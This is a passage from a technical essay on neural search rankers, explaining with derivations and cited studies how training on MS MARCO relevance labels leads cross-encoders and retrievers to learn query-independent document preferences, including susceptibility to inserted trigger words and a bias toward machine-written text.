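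Large search engines still use signals of this sort. In its opinion on remedies in the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) lists measures of page quality and popularity among the company's top-level ranking signals, along with signals from deep-learning models, and calls PageRank a key quality signal. Google also scores the pages it crawls and tries to keep the worst, such as spam pages, out of its index.

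A neural ranker has no separate term for any of this. Parry, Lionis and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Relevance Posterior in Neural Information Access*, argue that the prior is still there, mixed in with everything else. They start from a slightly different form of Bayes' rule,

$$p(d \mid q) = \frac{p(q \mid d)\,p(d)}{p(q)}$$

which asks which document in the collection the searcher wants, whereas the log-odds form asks of each document whether it is relevant. In both, the score is a prior times a match, or a sum of the two in logarithms. Relevance labels carry information about both, and an ordinary neural ranker has nothing in its design that would keep them apart, so training fits them with the same weights. Parry and colleagues conclude that the ranker has to work out facts about the document again for every query, although these never change.

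They object mainly to the wasted computation. They propose training a separate prior, storing its value for each document and adding it to the ranker's score, which improved BM25's rankings in their experiments. They also point out that engineers can audit or replace a separate prior without changing the rest of the system, which matters more for understanding triggers. If a PageRank term raises a page's score undeservedly, an engineer can see how much it contributed and reduce λ, but a cross-encoder has no comparable setting for whatever it has learned about the word "tornadoes".

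### When a prior becomes a shortcut

A prior is an average over the documents that people happened to write. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10% of the pages with a certain phrase in some training collection are relevant to a typical candidate query, compared with 5% of the pages without it. The phrase then raises the log-odds of relevance by about 0.75, and a ranker that adds 0.75 for it uses the evidence correctly. If someone then pastes the phrase into pages that didn't have it, those pages are still relevant 5% of the time, because nothing else about them has changed, but the ranker adds 0.75 to each one's score. The ranker hasn't changed, and what it learned is still true of the original pages.

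A document prior is sound as long as its cues are hard to fake or nobody tries to fake them. It becomes a shortcut when authors can simply write the cue into their documents. This would do no harm if the cue also made the page better. For example, a ranker that preferred pages with a clear definition in the first sentence would reward authors for adding one, which would help searchers. But adding "tornadoes" to the front of a page about mortgages doesn't make it more useful to anyone.

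Classical priors differ in how easily site owners can manipulate them. PageRank depends on links from other people's sites, which are harder to get than a word on one's own page. A short address or a recent date is much easier to arrange, and Kraaij and colleagues' result doesn't show what would happen if site owners began choosing addresses to suit the ranker. Secrecy can also protect a cue. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* quotes a filing in which Google argues that a leak of its spam scores would make them less useful for detecting spam. Google had an interest in saying so, since it was resisting an order to share those scores with competitors, but the argument is plausible.

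A cross-encoder that receives only the query and the passage is the most vulnerable to manipulation. It has no data on links or visits, so any prior it learns must depend on the passage's text, all of which the document's author wrote.

### The same average by another route

A positive trigger effect means, by arithmetic alone, that the document effect rose. It doesn't show how the network produced the rise, so none of this proves that triggers work through a learned prior.

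Suppose a five-word trigger adds an average of 2.0 points in each of three rankers. In the first, it adds about 2.0 points whatever the query is. In the second, a fifth of the queries match one of the five words and gain 10 points each, while the rest gain nothing. This is keyword stuffing, and it would work on BM25 with a long enough list of words, since a page containing thousands of different words matches something in almost any query. In the third, every query is weakly related to one of the words, perhaps "Wikipedia" for a question of fact and "childbirth" for anything about the body, and each connection adds about 2.0 points.

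Only the first ranker has a preference that ignores the query. The second, in which the trigger adds nothing for 80% of the queries, is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' average shift of 0.89 on MS MARCO, since at most 11% of those passages can have had no shift. The third is much harder to rule out because its score changes look just like those of the first, so measuring how much the changes vary between queries would not distinguish the two. Distinguishing them takes a different kind of test, such as giving the ranker the document without the query.

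## Why does training on relevance labels teach a ranker to judge the document alone?

A ranker can learn from its labels to prefer some documents regardless of the query, but only if the documents labelled relevant differ from the others in ways unrelated to the query. In MS MARCO they do, largely because the relevant and non-relevant passages were added to the training data in different ways.

### Where the positives and negatives come from

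Microsoft first made MS MARCO to test whether machines could read a text and answer questions about it. To build it, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016, *MS MARCO*) sampled queries from Bing's logs and kept those that a classifier labelled as questions. Bing found web pages for each question, and its passage retrieval system picked about ten passages from them. Paid editors saw these passages in ranked order when they marked them.

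Editors did not have to mark every passage that contained the answer, and nothing seems to have encouraged them to look for the best one. They usually marked only one. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports a single marked passage for 94% of the development queries. The ranking data excludes queries for which none of the passages contained an answer. According to *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* (Gupta and MacAvaney, 2022), this removed 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries.

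Rankers search a collection made by pooling all these passages, so Bing chose each of the 8.8 million for some question in the dataset. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) quotes the organisers of the TREC track, who consider this unrealistic because a real system doesn't know in advance what people will ask. The training labels cover at most about 6% of the collection, so the remaining passages can appear in training only as negatives.

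Gupta and MacAvaney note that the negatives in the official training data are sampled from the top 1,000 BM25 results for the query, so an editor need not have seen them. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) counts about 500,000 relevant pairs and 400 million non-relevant ones. It reports using equal numbers of both in each training batch to keep the ranker from simply learning to always predict "non-relevant".

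For the query about yoga from a chair, the positive might be the passage listing ten poses, because an editor used it to write an answer. The negative might be a furniture shop's description of its desk chairs, which Bing originally picked for a question about furniture. The positive had to be good enough to answer somebody's question, while the negative only had to share a word or two with the query.

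Across half a million queries, this should make the positives clearer and more self-contained than the negatives. A passage that states a fact in a full sentence is easy to write an answer from, whatever the question, while a fragment of a menu rarely is. The editors' habits may have added other differences. *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking* (2021) found that answers tend to come early in the marked passages, and *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering* (2020) suggests that editors gave up on a passage if its beginning didn't contain the answer.

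Some biases in the data don't affect the ranker this way. Gupta and MacAvaney found that about 47% of the development questions asking for a description or a number had dropped out, compared with 28% of those asking for a location, so places are over-represented among the positives. But the negatives for a question about a place also tend to mention places, because BM25 found them by matching words in the question. Much of this bias should therefore cancel out within each pair.

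### What score minimises the loss?

The next step is to work out what a ranker gains from such differences. Many rankers learn from pairs with a logistic loss, which for a query *q*, a positive *d*<sup>+</sup> and a negative *d*<sup>−</sup> is

$$L = \log\big(1 + e^{-(f(q,d^+) - f(q,d^-))}\big)$$

where *f* is the raw score. The loss shrinks as the positive's lead over the negative grows. Let *p*(*d* | *q*, +) be the probability that document *d* turns up as the positive for *q*, and *n*(*d* | *q*) the probability that it turns up as the negative.

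Now take any two documents, *a* and *b*, and write Δ for *f*(*q*, *a*) − *f*(*q*, *b*). Sometimes *a* is the positive and *b* the negative, and sometimes it is the other way round. Together these two cases contribute

$$p(a)\,n(b)\,\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) \;+\; p(b)\,n(a)\,\log(1+e^{\Delta})$$

to the average loss, leaving out the *q* for brevity. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

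$$e^{\Delta} = \frac{p(a)\,n(b)}{p(b)\,n(a)} \quad\text{or}\quad \Delta = \log\frac{p(a)}{n(a)} - \log\frac{p(b)}{n(b)}$$

So the best gap between two documents is the difference between two numbers, each of which belongs to one document. A single scoring function can therefore produce the best gap for every pair at once:

$$f^*(q,d) = \log p(d \mid q, +) \;-\; \log n(d \mid q) \;+\; c(q)$$

The last term can be any number that depends only on the query, and it has no influence on the order.

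The contrastive loss, which is more common in recent work, sets one positive against several negatives:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{f(q,d^+)}}{e^{f(q,d^+)} + \sum_k e^{f(q,d^-_k)}}$$

It has the same optimum. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proves a general version for negatives that all come from one fixed distribution. The argument works for one context at a time, so it also holds if each query has its own distribution of negatives. *Distillation versus Contrastive Learning* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar derivation for cross-encoders. The loss that Nogueira and Cho used, which treats each pair separately, leads to the same ratio, except that *c*(*q*) is no longer free. It depends on the proportion of positives among the query's training examples, and is zero if there are as many positives as negatives.

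The formula resembles the log-odds that a perfect ranker would compute, except that a trained ranker compares documents that editors marked as relevant with documents sampled as negatives, rather than all relevant documents with all non-relevant ones. Any feature that is more common among the marked documents than among the negatives raises the score, because the loss does not depend on whether the feature is related to the query.

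This optimum assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent the ratio, so real rankers only approximate it. It also doesn't determine how a ranker scores text unlike anything in training, such as Wang and colleagues' five promoting words in a row.

The hinge loss, another common choice for pairs, does not have this optimum. It is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; 1 - (f(q,d^+) - f(q,d^-))\big)$$

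and it falls to zero as soon as the positive leads by one point. For two documents considered alone, the best gap is one point in favour of the likelier positive, however much likelier it is. With three documents this becomes impossible. If *a* should lead *b* by one point and *b* should lead *c* by one point, then *a* leads *c* by two, but the best gap for that pair is also one. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, use this three-item argument, in a setting without queries, and go on to prove that minimising the hinge loss need not produce the best order even with unlimited data.

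Wang and colleagues trained their rankers to maximise a margin, which suggests a hinge loss, so the exact formula may not describe the rankers with the best-documented triggers. The effect should still go in the same direction. If some positives score less than one point above their paired negatives, a small bonus for a feature that is more common among positives will lower the average loss, provided the feature is unrelated to which pairs fall short.

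### What one feature is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of positives open with a definition and only 30% of negatives do, and that this is true for every query and independent of all other evidence. Under the logistic loss, the best score for an opening definition is

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.3} = +0.69 \quad\text{if present,}\qquad \log\frac{0.4}{0.7} = -0.56 \quad\text{if absent.}$$

A passage with a definition therefore scores 1.25 points higher than an otherwise identical passage without one. If a second passage has no definition but earns one more point for matching the query, the first still scores 0.25 higher. An author who adds a definition to a page that lacked one raises its score by 1.25 points for every query.

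The bonus of 0.69 assumes that opening with a definition is independent of the other features the ranker scores. Passages that open with a definition probably also have an encyclopedic style. If the ranker already raises scores for that style, the definition adds less information, and the correct bonus is smaller than 0.69. It could even be negative if, among passages of the same style, definitions were less common among positives than among negatives.

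### Different negatives, different preferences

The score also depends on the negatives. If 60% of the negatives also opened with a definition, the feature would have no effect on the score. If 75% of them did, a definition would lower the passage's score by 0.22 points and its absence would raise it by 0.47. The positives and the usefulness of definitions to searchers are the same in all three cases. A ranker's learned preference among documents therefore reflects both the document prior and how somebody picked the negatives.

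A likely side effect of training on BM25 negatives is that the ranker learns to score repetitive text lower. BM25 gives a passage a higher score when it repeats a query word, so the negatives probably include many lists and catalogues. Repetitive text seldom answers a question anyway, but training on these negatives would lower its score further.

Newer rankers usually train on hard negatives. Xu and colleagues, for example, drew theirs from the top 200 results of a dense retriever built on a seven-billion-parameter language model. A passage that a neural retriever ranks highly probably has many of the features that neural rankers score highly, so those features should be less useful for telling positives from negatives.

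Hard negatives also include more passages that are in fact relevant. Arabzadeh and colleagues cite a manual check by the developers of RocketQA, a dense retriever, who found that 70% of the top-ranked unlabeled passages were relevant or highly relevant. In their own experiment, Arabzadeh and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare the passage labeled relevant with a neural ranker's top result. When the two differed, the workers preferred the ranker's top result for 2,996 of 5,112 queries. Using good answers as negatives because no editor labeled them weakens whatever link there is between the label and being a good passage. The problem is much smaller when negatives are drawn at random from 1,000 BM25 results, and Gupta and MacAvaney expect it to be rare in that case.

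A growing number of rankers are trained by distillation, learning from another ranker's scores instead of from the labels. The student's loss is lowest when its score for each candidate equals the teacher's score plus a number that depends only on the query. This optimum does not depend on the distribution of negatives, but a student that reaches it will have the same preferences as its teacher, including any preference for encyclopedic passages that the teacher learned from its labels.

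Distillation is popular because it makes rankers more effective. On the MS MARCO development queries, Xu and colleagues' smallest ranker reached a mean reciprocal rank of 43.5 when it learned from a larger teacher and 42.1 when it learned from the labels. *Disentangling Locality and Entropy in Ranking Distillation* (Parry, Ganguly and MacAvaney, 2025) compares ways of choosing the training passages for students. Complicated methods, some of which use a dozen models to find hard negatives, were about as effective as simple ones. We would expect this if the teacher's scores matter more than the choice of negatives. However, both papers measure ranking quality, and a ranker's document effects could change a good deal without changing its nDCG@10. These results also don't address whether deliberately changing the negatives could correct unwanted preferences.

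### Predicting relevance without a query

The derivation shows that training rewards a ranker for learning document features that differ between positives and negatives. How much these features differ in MS MARCO has to be measured experimentally, most directly by removing the query and testing whether a model can still predict the label.

Chang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Passage Quality Estimation for Static Pruning*, did this for a practical reason. Storing and searching a passage costs money, and they wanted to find passages that were unlikely to answer any query, so that a search engine could leave them out of its index. They trained T5 on the official MS MARCO training data with the queries removed. The input was monoT5's little form without the line for the query. This makes it a passage quality model. Its best possible output, apart from a constant, is

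$$g^*(d) = \log \sum_q P(q)\,p(d \mid q, +) \;-\; \log \sum_q P(q)\,n(d \mid q)$$

which compares how often a passage turns up as a positive, over all queries, with how often it turns up as a negative.

The test used all the passages known to be relevant to a query in the development set or in the 2019 and 2020 TREC sets, except those that had been positives in training. It measured how well the model ranked these above the other passages in the collection, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant passage gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

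The quality model had an AUC of 0.68. The next best estimator, at 0.56, was a document weight that the neural ranker EPIC learns as a by-product of its training. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, reached 0.54 with GPT-2. Simple word statistics, such as the share of distinct words in a passage, did little better than chance overall. General fluency evidently doesn't make a passage likely to be relevant, or at least GPT-2's perplexity doesn't capture fluency.

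The invented definition feature, found in 60% of passages on one side and 30% on the other, would have an AUC of 0.65 if used alone. The model's 0.68 reflects everything it could learn about a passage without its query, so all of that predicts relevance only slightly better than one such feature. This is a modest signal, and Chang and colleagues call the task difficult, but 0.68 may understate how much a passage's text reveals. Many passages in the "other" group would answer some question that nobody in the dataset asked. Chang and colleagues also believe that Bing's passage system had already removed a lot of poor text, which would have been the easiest to recognise.

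They then removed the lowest-scoring passages from the collection and ran four search systems on the rest. The table shows the largest share they could remove while the results stayed statistically equivalent, meaning no more than 5% worse. The first figure in each cell is for the MS MARCO development queries and the second is for the TREC queries.

| Passages removed according to | BM25 | Dense retriever | Learned keyword weights | BM25, then cross-encoder |
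|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 quality model | 60% / 30% | 30% / 25% | 30% / 25% | 30% / 30% |
| EPIC's document weight | 15% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Chance | 5% / 10% | 5% / 15% | 5% / 15% | 5% / 10% |

A search engine can apparently drop a quarter of this collection without looking at any queries and return results that are almost as good. But the last row shows that removing passages at random also does fairly little harm on the TREC queries, which have many relevant passages each. On those queries, the model's advantage over random removal is 10 to 20 percentage points.

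The passages the model ranks lowest are mostly poor ones. For the smallest version of the model, the lowest comes from an index page that strings together symptoms and diseases and sends the reader elsewhere. Text with a lot of repetition, including some song lyrics, also tends to score low. A directory of HBO channels is wrongly placed near the bottom even though it answers the query "hbo hd channel number". Its low score is reasonable for an average query, but a ranker also needs the query to recognize when the directory is relevant.

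### A real prior or the editors' habits?

Some of what the model learned may be specific to MS MARCO's labels. Chang and colleagues trained the model in three sizes. Under BM25, the largest could remove 60% of passages for the development queries, the middle one 50% and the smallest 35%. For the TREC queries, the largest could remove 30% and the other two 35%. The development labels came from the same annotation process as the training labels, but the TREC grades did not. Chang and colleagues suspect that the largest model over-fitted to MS MARCO's labels. If so, it partly prefers passages that MS MARCO's editors tended to pick, rather than useful ones.

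Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), who made the dataset, raised a similar worry in *MS MARCO*. They wrote that BERT-style rankers might be learning "quirks of the MS MARCO sparse labeling" and that their gains would then vanish under a different judging scheme. The gains remained when TREC's assessors relabelled the results. But those assessors also give low grades to passages that answer nothing, so a ranker that had only learned to recognise such passages would improve somewhat under both schemes.

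The transfer tests are the best evidence that the quality model learned more than editors' habits. Without further training, its smallest version could remove at least 20% of the passages in the second edition of MS MARCO, a more naturally constructed collection of 138 million passages. It also worked on CORD-19, a collection of research papers about the coronavirus, where Chang and colleagues used titles and abstracts. At least 30% of these texts could be removed with equivalent results for the two stronger search systems, and BM25 and the dense retriever improved. Nobody at Bing had picked these abstracts to answer web searchers' questions, so whatever the model recognises in them must be fairly general, although the test doesn't identify what it is.

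None of this shows that a ranker uses the same information. A model without the query can use only the document, but a ranker can also check whether the document matches the query. A match is far stronger evidence in most cases, and the ranker may learn to rely on it almost completely. The derivation implies that training rewards using both kinds of evidence. Researchers have since tested whether trained rankers do so by comparing their scores with a quality model's.

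### The precedent in language inference

Researchers in natural language inference ran the same kind of test several years earlier. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) trained a simple classifier to predict a hypothesis's label without its premise, using only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier did well enough for the paper to conclude that a model can perform well on these datasets without doing any inference. In one example, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. To contradict it, an annotator wrote that she was not taking money for them. To write a neutral sentence, another added that she was selling them to provide for her family. In this way, negation became a sign of contradiction, and statements of purpose became a sign of a neutral label. Poliak and colleagues named the phenomenon hypothesis-only bias in 2018, and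 *HypoNLI* (2020) traces it to the human annotators.

This bias has persisted. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also have high accuracy on hypotheses written by language models. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a hypothesis-only model associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" most strongly with contradiction. "Nobody" is also one of the triggers Wallace and colleagues found.

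The comparison with ranking is close but not exact. In SNLI, the link between "nobody" and contradiction comes purely from how the annotators worked. MS MARCO's editors chose among passages that other people had written for their own purposes. They were often right to pass over an index page, and a good ranker should learn from that. A signal that remains without the query can therefore be partly a true document prior and partly a defect, whereas in an inference dataset any signal that remains without the premise is a defect.

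In natural language inference, researchers have shown that one part of the input predicts the label, identified the words responsible, and used similar words as triggers on trained models. For MS MARCO, they have taken only the first step, because Chang and colleagues did not report which words raise their model's score. Adding promoting words such as "tornadoes" to passages and scoring the passages with the quality model would be a simple way to test whether those words work through a learned prior.

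## Do trained cross-encoders in fact score the document alone?

Trained cross-encoders rank documents differently for different queries, so their scores don't depend on the document alone. Part of the score could still depend only on the document, since training on MS MARCO rewards both judging the passage itself and matching it to the query. How much each contributes has to be measured. Researchers have compared a ranker's weights before and after training, combined rankers with a separate quality score, and tested rankers on pairs of texts that differ in one respect.

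### What changes when T5 becomes a ranker

In *Revealing MonoT5's Learning Mechanisms via Prompt-Token Adaptation*, Braga, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim. They hypothesise that monoT5, the ranker that answers "true" or "false", primarily learned to evaluate a passage's quality rather than its relevance to the query. Braga's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models in Natural Language Processing* (2026), describes the experiments in full.

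The team subtracted the weights of the original T5 from those of monoT5, one matrix at a time, and measured the size of each difference Δ in two ways:

$$\|\Delta\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}^2} \qquad\qquad \|\Delta\|_{\max} = \max_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|$$

The Frobenius norm on the left combines all the changes in a matrix, so it tends to be higher for big matrices. The maximum on the right is the largest change to any single weight. Both were highest for the embedding matrix, which holds a 768-number vector for each of the 32,128 tokens in the vocabulary. In the attention and feed-forward layers, which combine the two texts, every weight changed by less than 1.

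Even in the embedding matrix, most vectors kept almost the same direction. The main exceptions were the tokens in monoT5's prompt template ("Query", "Document", "Relevant" and the colon) and its output words, "true" and "false". "Document" changed direction the most.

The team then trained Light-monoT5, a version in which only the vectors for the five words and the end-of-sequence marker could change. These vectors contain 6 × 768 = 4,608 numbers, or 0.002% of the model. The table gives nDCG@10 for reordering BM25's top 100 on the two TREC sets and on DL-Hard, a harder set of queries for the same passages.

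| What training could change | Numbers changed | 2019 | 2020 | DL-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (T5 as it was) | 0 | .343 | .231 | .110 |
| "true" and "false" | 1,536 | .457 | .381 | .164 |
| "Query" | 768 | .610 | .582 | .335 |
| Five words and the end marker | 4,608 | .696 | .631 | .347 |
| The whole model | 223 million | .701 | .679 | .400 |
| (BM25 without a reranker) | | .479 | .494 | .274 |

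Training only 4,608 parameters gave 82% to 99% of the improvement over the original T5 that came from training all 223 million. The two trained models passed a statistical test of equivalence on the 2019 queries, but the fully trained model, monoT5, was significantly better on the other two sets, by about 0.05. With the large version of T5, the gaps were smaller (0.009 to 0.026) and not significant, but the models did not pass the equivalence test.

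A few thousand numbers leave very little room for learning how to compare texts. T5 had already been trained on question answering and sentence similarity, so the new vectors presumably activate an ability it already had. Braga goes further and reasons that if T5 could already match queries with passages, full training must have mainly taught it to recognise good passages.

That step is much weaker. The light model learned from the same positives and negatives as the full one, so training rewarded both equally for learning quality. Six vectors that enter every calculation could steer the network towards quality, matching or both, and the fact that they suffice doesn't show which. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. The prompt words occur in every training example, so training adjusts their vectors at every step, whatever the model is learning. The changes in the attention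 layers are small, but each output there is a sum of 768 products, so many small changes can add up. These changes may well explain the full model's lead on the 2020 queries and DL-Hard.

The score also need not depend mainly on what training added. If T5 already had all its skill at matching and training added only a sense of quality, the finished ranker's scores could still depend mostly on the match.

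To test the hypothesis, the team used the passage quality model that Chang and colleagues had trained without queries. They removed the lowest-scoring passages from MS MARCO, ran BM25 on the rest and reordered the results with Light-monoT5. If monoT5's advantage came from detecting poor passages, Light-monoT5 should perform about as well once those passages were gone. On the 2019 queries, Light-monoT5 did not differ significantly from monoT5 even with half the collection removed. Braga reports a similar pattern on DL-Hard, particularly for the base model, and concludes that monoT5 learned to classify quality rather than relevance.

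But on the 2019 queries the light model already matched monoT5 before pruning, so there was no difference for pruning to reduce. Chang and colleagues had also shown that removing about 30% of this collection can have little effect on a search system's TREC results, so it is no surprise that the light model performs about as well after moderate pruning as before. DL-Hard is the better test because the full model started out ahead there. Even on DL-Hard, the convincing result would be that pruning helps the light model more than the full one, and the thesis doesn't report that comparison. Finding no significant difference on a few dozen queries is also weak evidence that none exists.

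Light-monoT5 may be more useful for testing whether favoured tokens come from pretraining or from search data. Training changed only the word vectors in its prompt and left T5's other word vectors and all its layers as they were, so it can't have given the model a separate preference for "tornadoes". If that word raised Light-monoT5's scores as much as monoT5's, the preference would have to come from how T5 already represented the word, together with the general way the new vectors steer the network.

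### Adding a quality score from outside

If a ranker has already learned a document prior, adding a separate measure of passage quality shouldn't help. Parry and colleagues ran an experiment that seems to test this. They added the output of Chang and colleagues' quality models, in three sizes, to the scores that two first-stage systems, BM25 and SPLADE, gave the top 1,000 passages per query. SPLADE is a neural retriever that weights words, including related words missing from the text, and then scores passages much as a keyword system would. A cross-encoder built from Electra then reordered the top 100 passages of each new list. The table shows nDCG@10, averaged over the 2019 and 2020 queries.

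| Quality model added to the first stage | BM25 | BM25, then cross-encoder | SPLADE | SPLADE, then cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .4724 | .7059 | .7258 | .7685 |
| Tiny | .5056 | .7097 | .6687 | .7672 |
| Small | .5099 | .7106 | .6924 | .7669 |
| Base | .5034 | .7116 | .6821 | .7647 |

BM25 gained up to 0.0375, while the cross-encoder after it gained at most 0.0057. It is tempting to conclude that the cross-encoder already knew what the quality model had to offer. To see why that would explain the figures, write a ranker's score as a match *m* plus some multiple *a* of the prior π, and add the prior once more:

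$$m(q,d) + a\,\pi(d) + \pi(d) \;=\; m(q,d) + (a+1)\,\pi(d)$$

If the ideal multiple is 1, a ranker with *a* = 0, such as BM25, ends up with the right amount, while a ranker that already had the right amount ends up with twice that.

However, the cross-encoder rescores the 100 passages without using the quality score or the combined score that selected them. The quality model can therefore affect the final order only by changing which passages are in the top 100. Parry and colleagues found that it brought more relevant passages into BM25's top 100. A few more good candidates could explain the small gain even if the cross-encoder took no account of quality. So the comparison is consistent with a prior inside the cross-encoder, but is a very weak test of it.

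A ceiling on the measure is a less likely explanation, because the same cross-encoder scored higher with SPLADE's candidates (.7685) than with BM25's. Its score with BM25's candidates was probably limited by the relevant passages that BM25 failed to find, most of which were still missing after the quality model was applied.

The SPLADE column is more informative because there the quality score is added to the score of a neural ranker trained on relevance data. All three quality models made SPLADE's rankings worse. Parry and colleagues suggest that the addition partly counts the same signal twice, which is the case of *a* = 1 in the equation. But they deliberately fixed the weight of the quality score at 1 and didn't adjust its scale to suit either system, and a weight that suits BM25 may be far too large for SPLADE. Adding an imprecise score like this one can also do more harm to a good ranking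 than to a poor one. One could check by tuning the weight on separate queries. If SPLADE already contains the prior, the best weight should be close to zero. Running the same experiment with a cross-encoder's scores would test cross-encoders directly, which this experiment doesn't do.

These results bear on Braga's claim. Adding quality to BM25 improved it by 0.0375, about a sixth of the cross-encoder's improvement of 0.2335. That fraction is only a rough guide, because a better weight might increase it and this cross-encoder isn't monoT5. Still, it would have to be more than three times as large for judging passages without the query to account for most of a cross-encoder's advantage over BM25.

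The benefit also depended on the type of query. Parry and colleagues saw improvements in the reordered results mostly for queries about definitions, people, prices and dates, where a concise, factual page tends to be the right answer. Results for some open-ended queries got slightly worse, possibly because the quality score favoured well-written passages only loosely related to the subject. The gain was larger with a language-model reranker, whose output depends on the order in which it receives the candidates.

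### Pairs of texts that differ in one respect

A more direct approach is to change one property of a text and see what happens to its score. MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *ABNIRML*, built a large set of such tests and ran them on, among others, a BERT cross-encoder and monoT5, both trained on MS MARCO. Each test consists of many triples of a query *q* and two texts, *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub>. A triple counts as

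$$\begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } s(q,d_1) - s(q,d_2) > \delta \\ -1 & \text{if } s(q,d_1) - s(q,d_2) < -\delta \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the result is the average. The threshold δ is the ranker's median gap between neighbouring passages in the top ten, so a difference that counts is typically large enough to make two of them change places. A result of +0.10 means that the ranker clearly preferred the first text in 10 percentage points more of the pairs than it clearly preferred the second.

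| First text compared with second text | BM25 | BERT | monoT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent correction / original sentence | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| The same, with correct spelling in both | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Formal / informal wording | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
| Longer / shorter passage of the same grade | −0.05 | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Passage plus a non-relevant sentence / passage alone | −0.03 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
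| The bare query / a real passage | +0.99 | +0.98 | +0.67 |

To test the effect of fluency, MacAvaney and colleagues compared sentences from English tests with corrections by fluent speakers. The query was a noun phrase that occurred in both versions, so neither had an advantage in matching it word for word. Both cross-encoders scored the corrected sentences slightly higher. This is the best evidence so far that their scores depend on something other than the match with the query, but clumsy sentences may also be harder for the network to interpret, in which case the corrections help by making an existing match clearer.

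The results for formality were mixed. The sentences came from Yahoo Answers, and the query was the original question. monoT5 preferred formal wording in answers about entertainment (+0.19) and had no significant preference in answers about family and relationships. BERT preferred informal answers about family (−0.13) and had no significant preference about entertainment. MacAvaney and colleagues suggest that MS MARCO's editors may have tended to choose formal passages, but both rankers were trained on those editors' labels, so the labels alone can't explain why the rankers disagree.

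The difference in pretraining doesn't fully explain this either. EPIC, the ranker whose document weights Chang and colleagues compared with their quality model, also started from BERT and trained on MS MARCO, yet it scored formal text higher overall. Removing common words and punctuation divided the rankers even more sharply, raising BERT's scores on balance (+0.18) and lowering monoT5's and EPIC's (−0.83 and −0.94). No training passage looks like the stripped text, so these scores are extrapolations. The effect on BERT's scores also depended on the query, since the removal raised them for non-relevant passages and lowered them for relevant ones.

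Length has little effect in these tests, at least between different passages with the same relevance grade. Strong preferences can cancel out to give a result near zero, but the document effect depends on the average. Rankers also differ in how much detail they prefer. When the query was the headline of a news story, BERT preferred one-sentence summaries to full BBC articles (+0.49), while monoT5 was almost neutral. For stories from CNN and the Daily Mail, monoT5 strongly preferred the full article (−0.64 and −0.68).

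In the experiment closest to adding a trigger, MacAvaney and colleagues took a sentence from a passage that assessors had graded irrelevant and added it to the end of another passage. Both cross-encoders, BERT and monoT5, tended to score the longer version higher. BM25's scores for non-relevant passages also rose slightly (+0.06), which can only happen if some of the added sentences contained query words. The evidence is therefore clearer for relevant passages, where BM25's scores fell (−0.18) but BERT's and monoT5's still rose (+0.13 and +0.27). The sentence was different each time, so this doesn't show that one fixed string would work, but it does show that unhelpful text can raise a cross-encoder's score even when nobody has searched for text that does so.

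The last row of the table sets a limit on how much the document alone can matter. The researchers replaced each passage with the text of the query. A page that contains only the words "can you do yoga from a chair" is worthless to someone who asks that question, and a model of passage quality would be unlikely to rate it highly. Yet BERT scored the bare query higher almost every time, even against passages that answered the question (+0.96). monoT5 also scored it higher on balance, but less consistently (+0.82 against non-relevant passages and +0.27 against relevant ones). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that monoT5 mainly learned quality, though the smaller effect suggests that it gives more weight to the passage itself than BERT does.

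### Machine-written text

Other studies change a text's style while trying to preserve its meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 and ChatGPT rewrite the documents of existing test collections and mixed the rewrites with the originals. Neural retrievers tended to rank the machine-written versions higher, which the researchers called source bias. They also reported that the bias was more severe in neural rerankers.

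If an original and its rewrite are equally relevant, a consistent preference for one of them must come from something other than relevance. But a rewrite may change how well the text matches the query. On NQ320K, a collection of Wikipedia passages, Dai and colleagues found that a typical rewrite kept only about 60% of the original's words. If Llama 2 replaces unusual words with common ones, and searchers also type common words, the rewrite matches their queries better.

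Later work has concentrated on dense retrievers, and its results suggest that relevance labels are responsible. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) reproduced the preference for machine-generated text in four retrievers trained on MS MARCO, but found no consistent preference in retrievers trained without relevance labels. One of these, Contriever, was better at finding the human-written version on SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, with an nDCG@1 of 27.7 for human text and 22.7 for machine text on a scale of 0 to 100. After training on MS MARCO, it scored 24.0 for human text and 31.0 for machine text.

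Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, went on to vary the negatives. In one condition, they used only in-batch negatives, which are passages labelled relevant to other queries. The formula for the best score makes a clear prediction about this case. The distribution of negatives is now the distribution of positives averaged over all queries, *p*(*d* | +), so the best score becomes

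$$f^*(q,d) = \log\frac{p(d \mid q, +)}{p(d \mid +)} + c(q)$$

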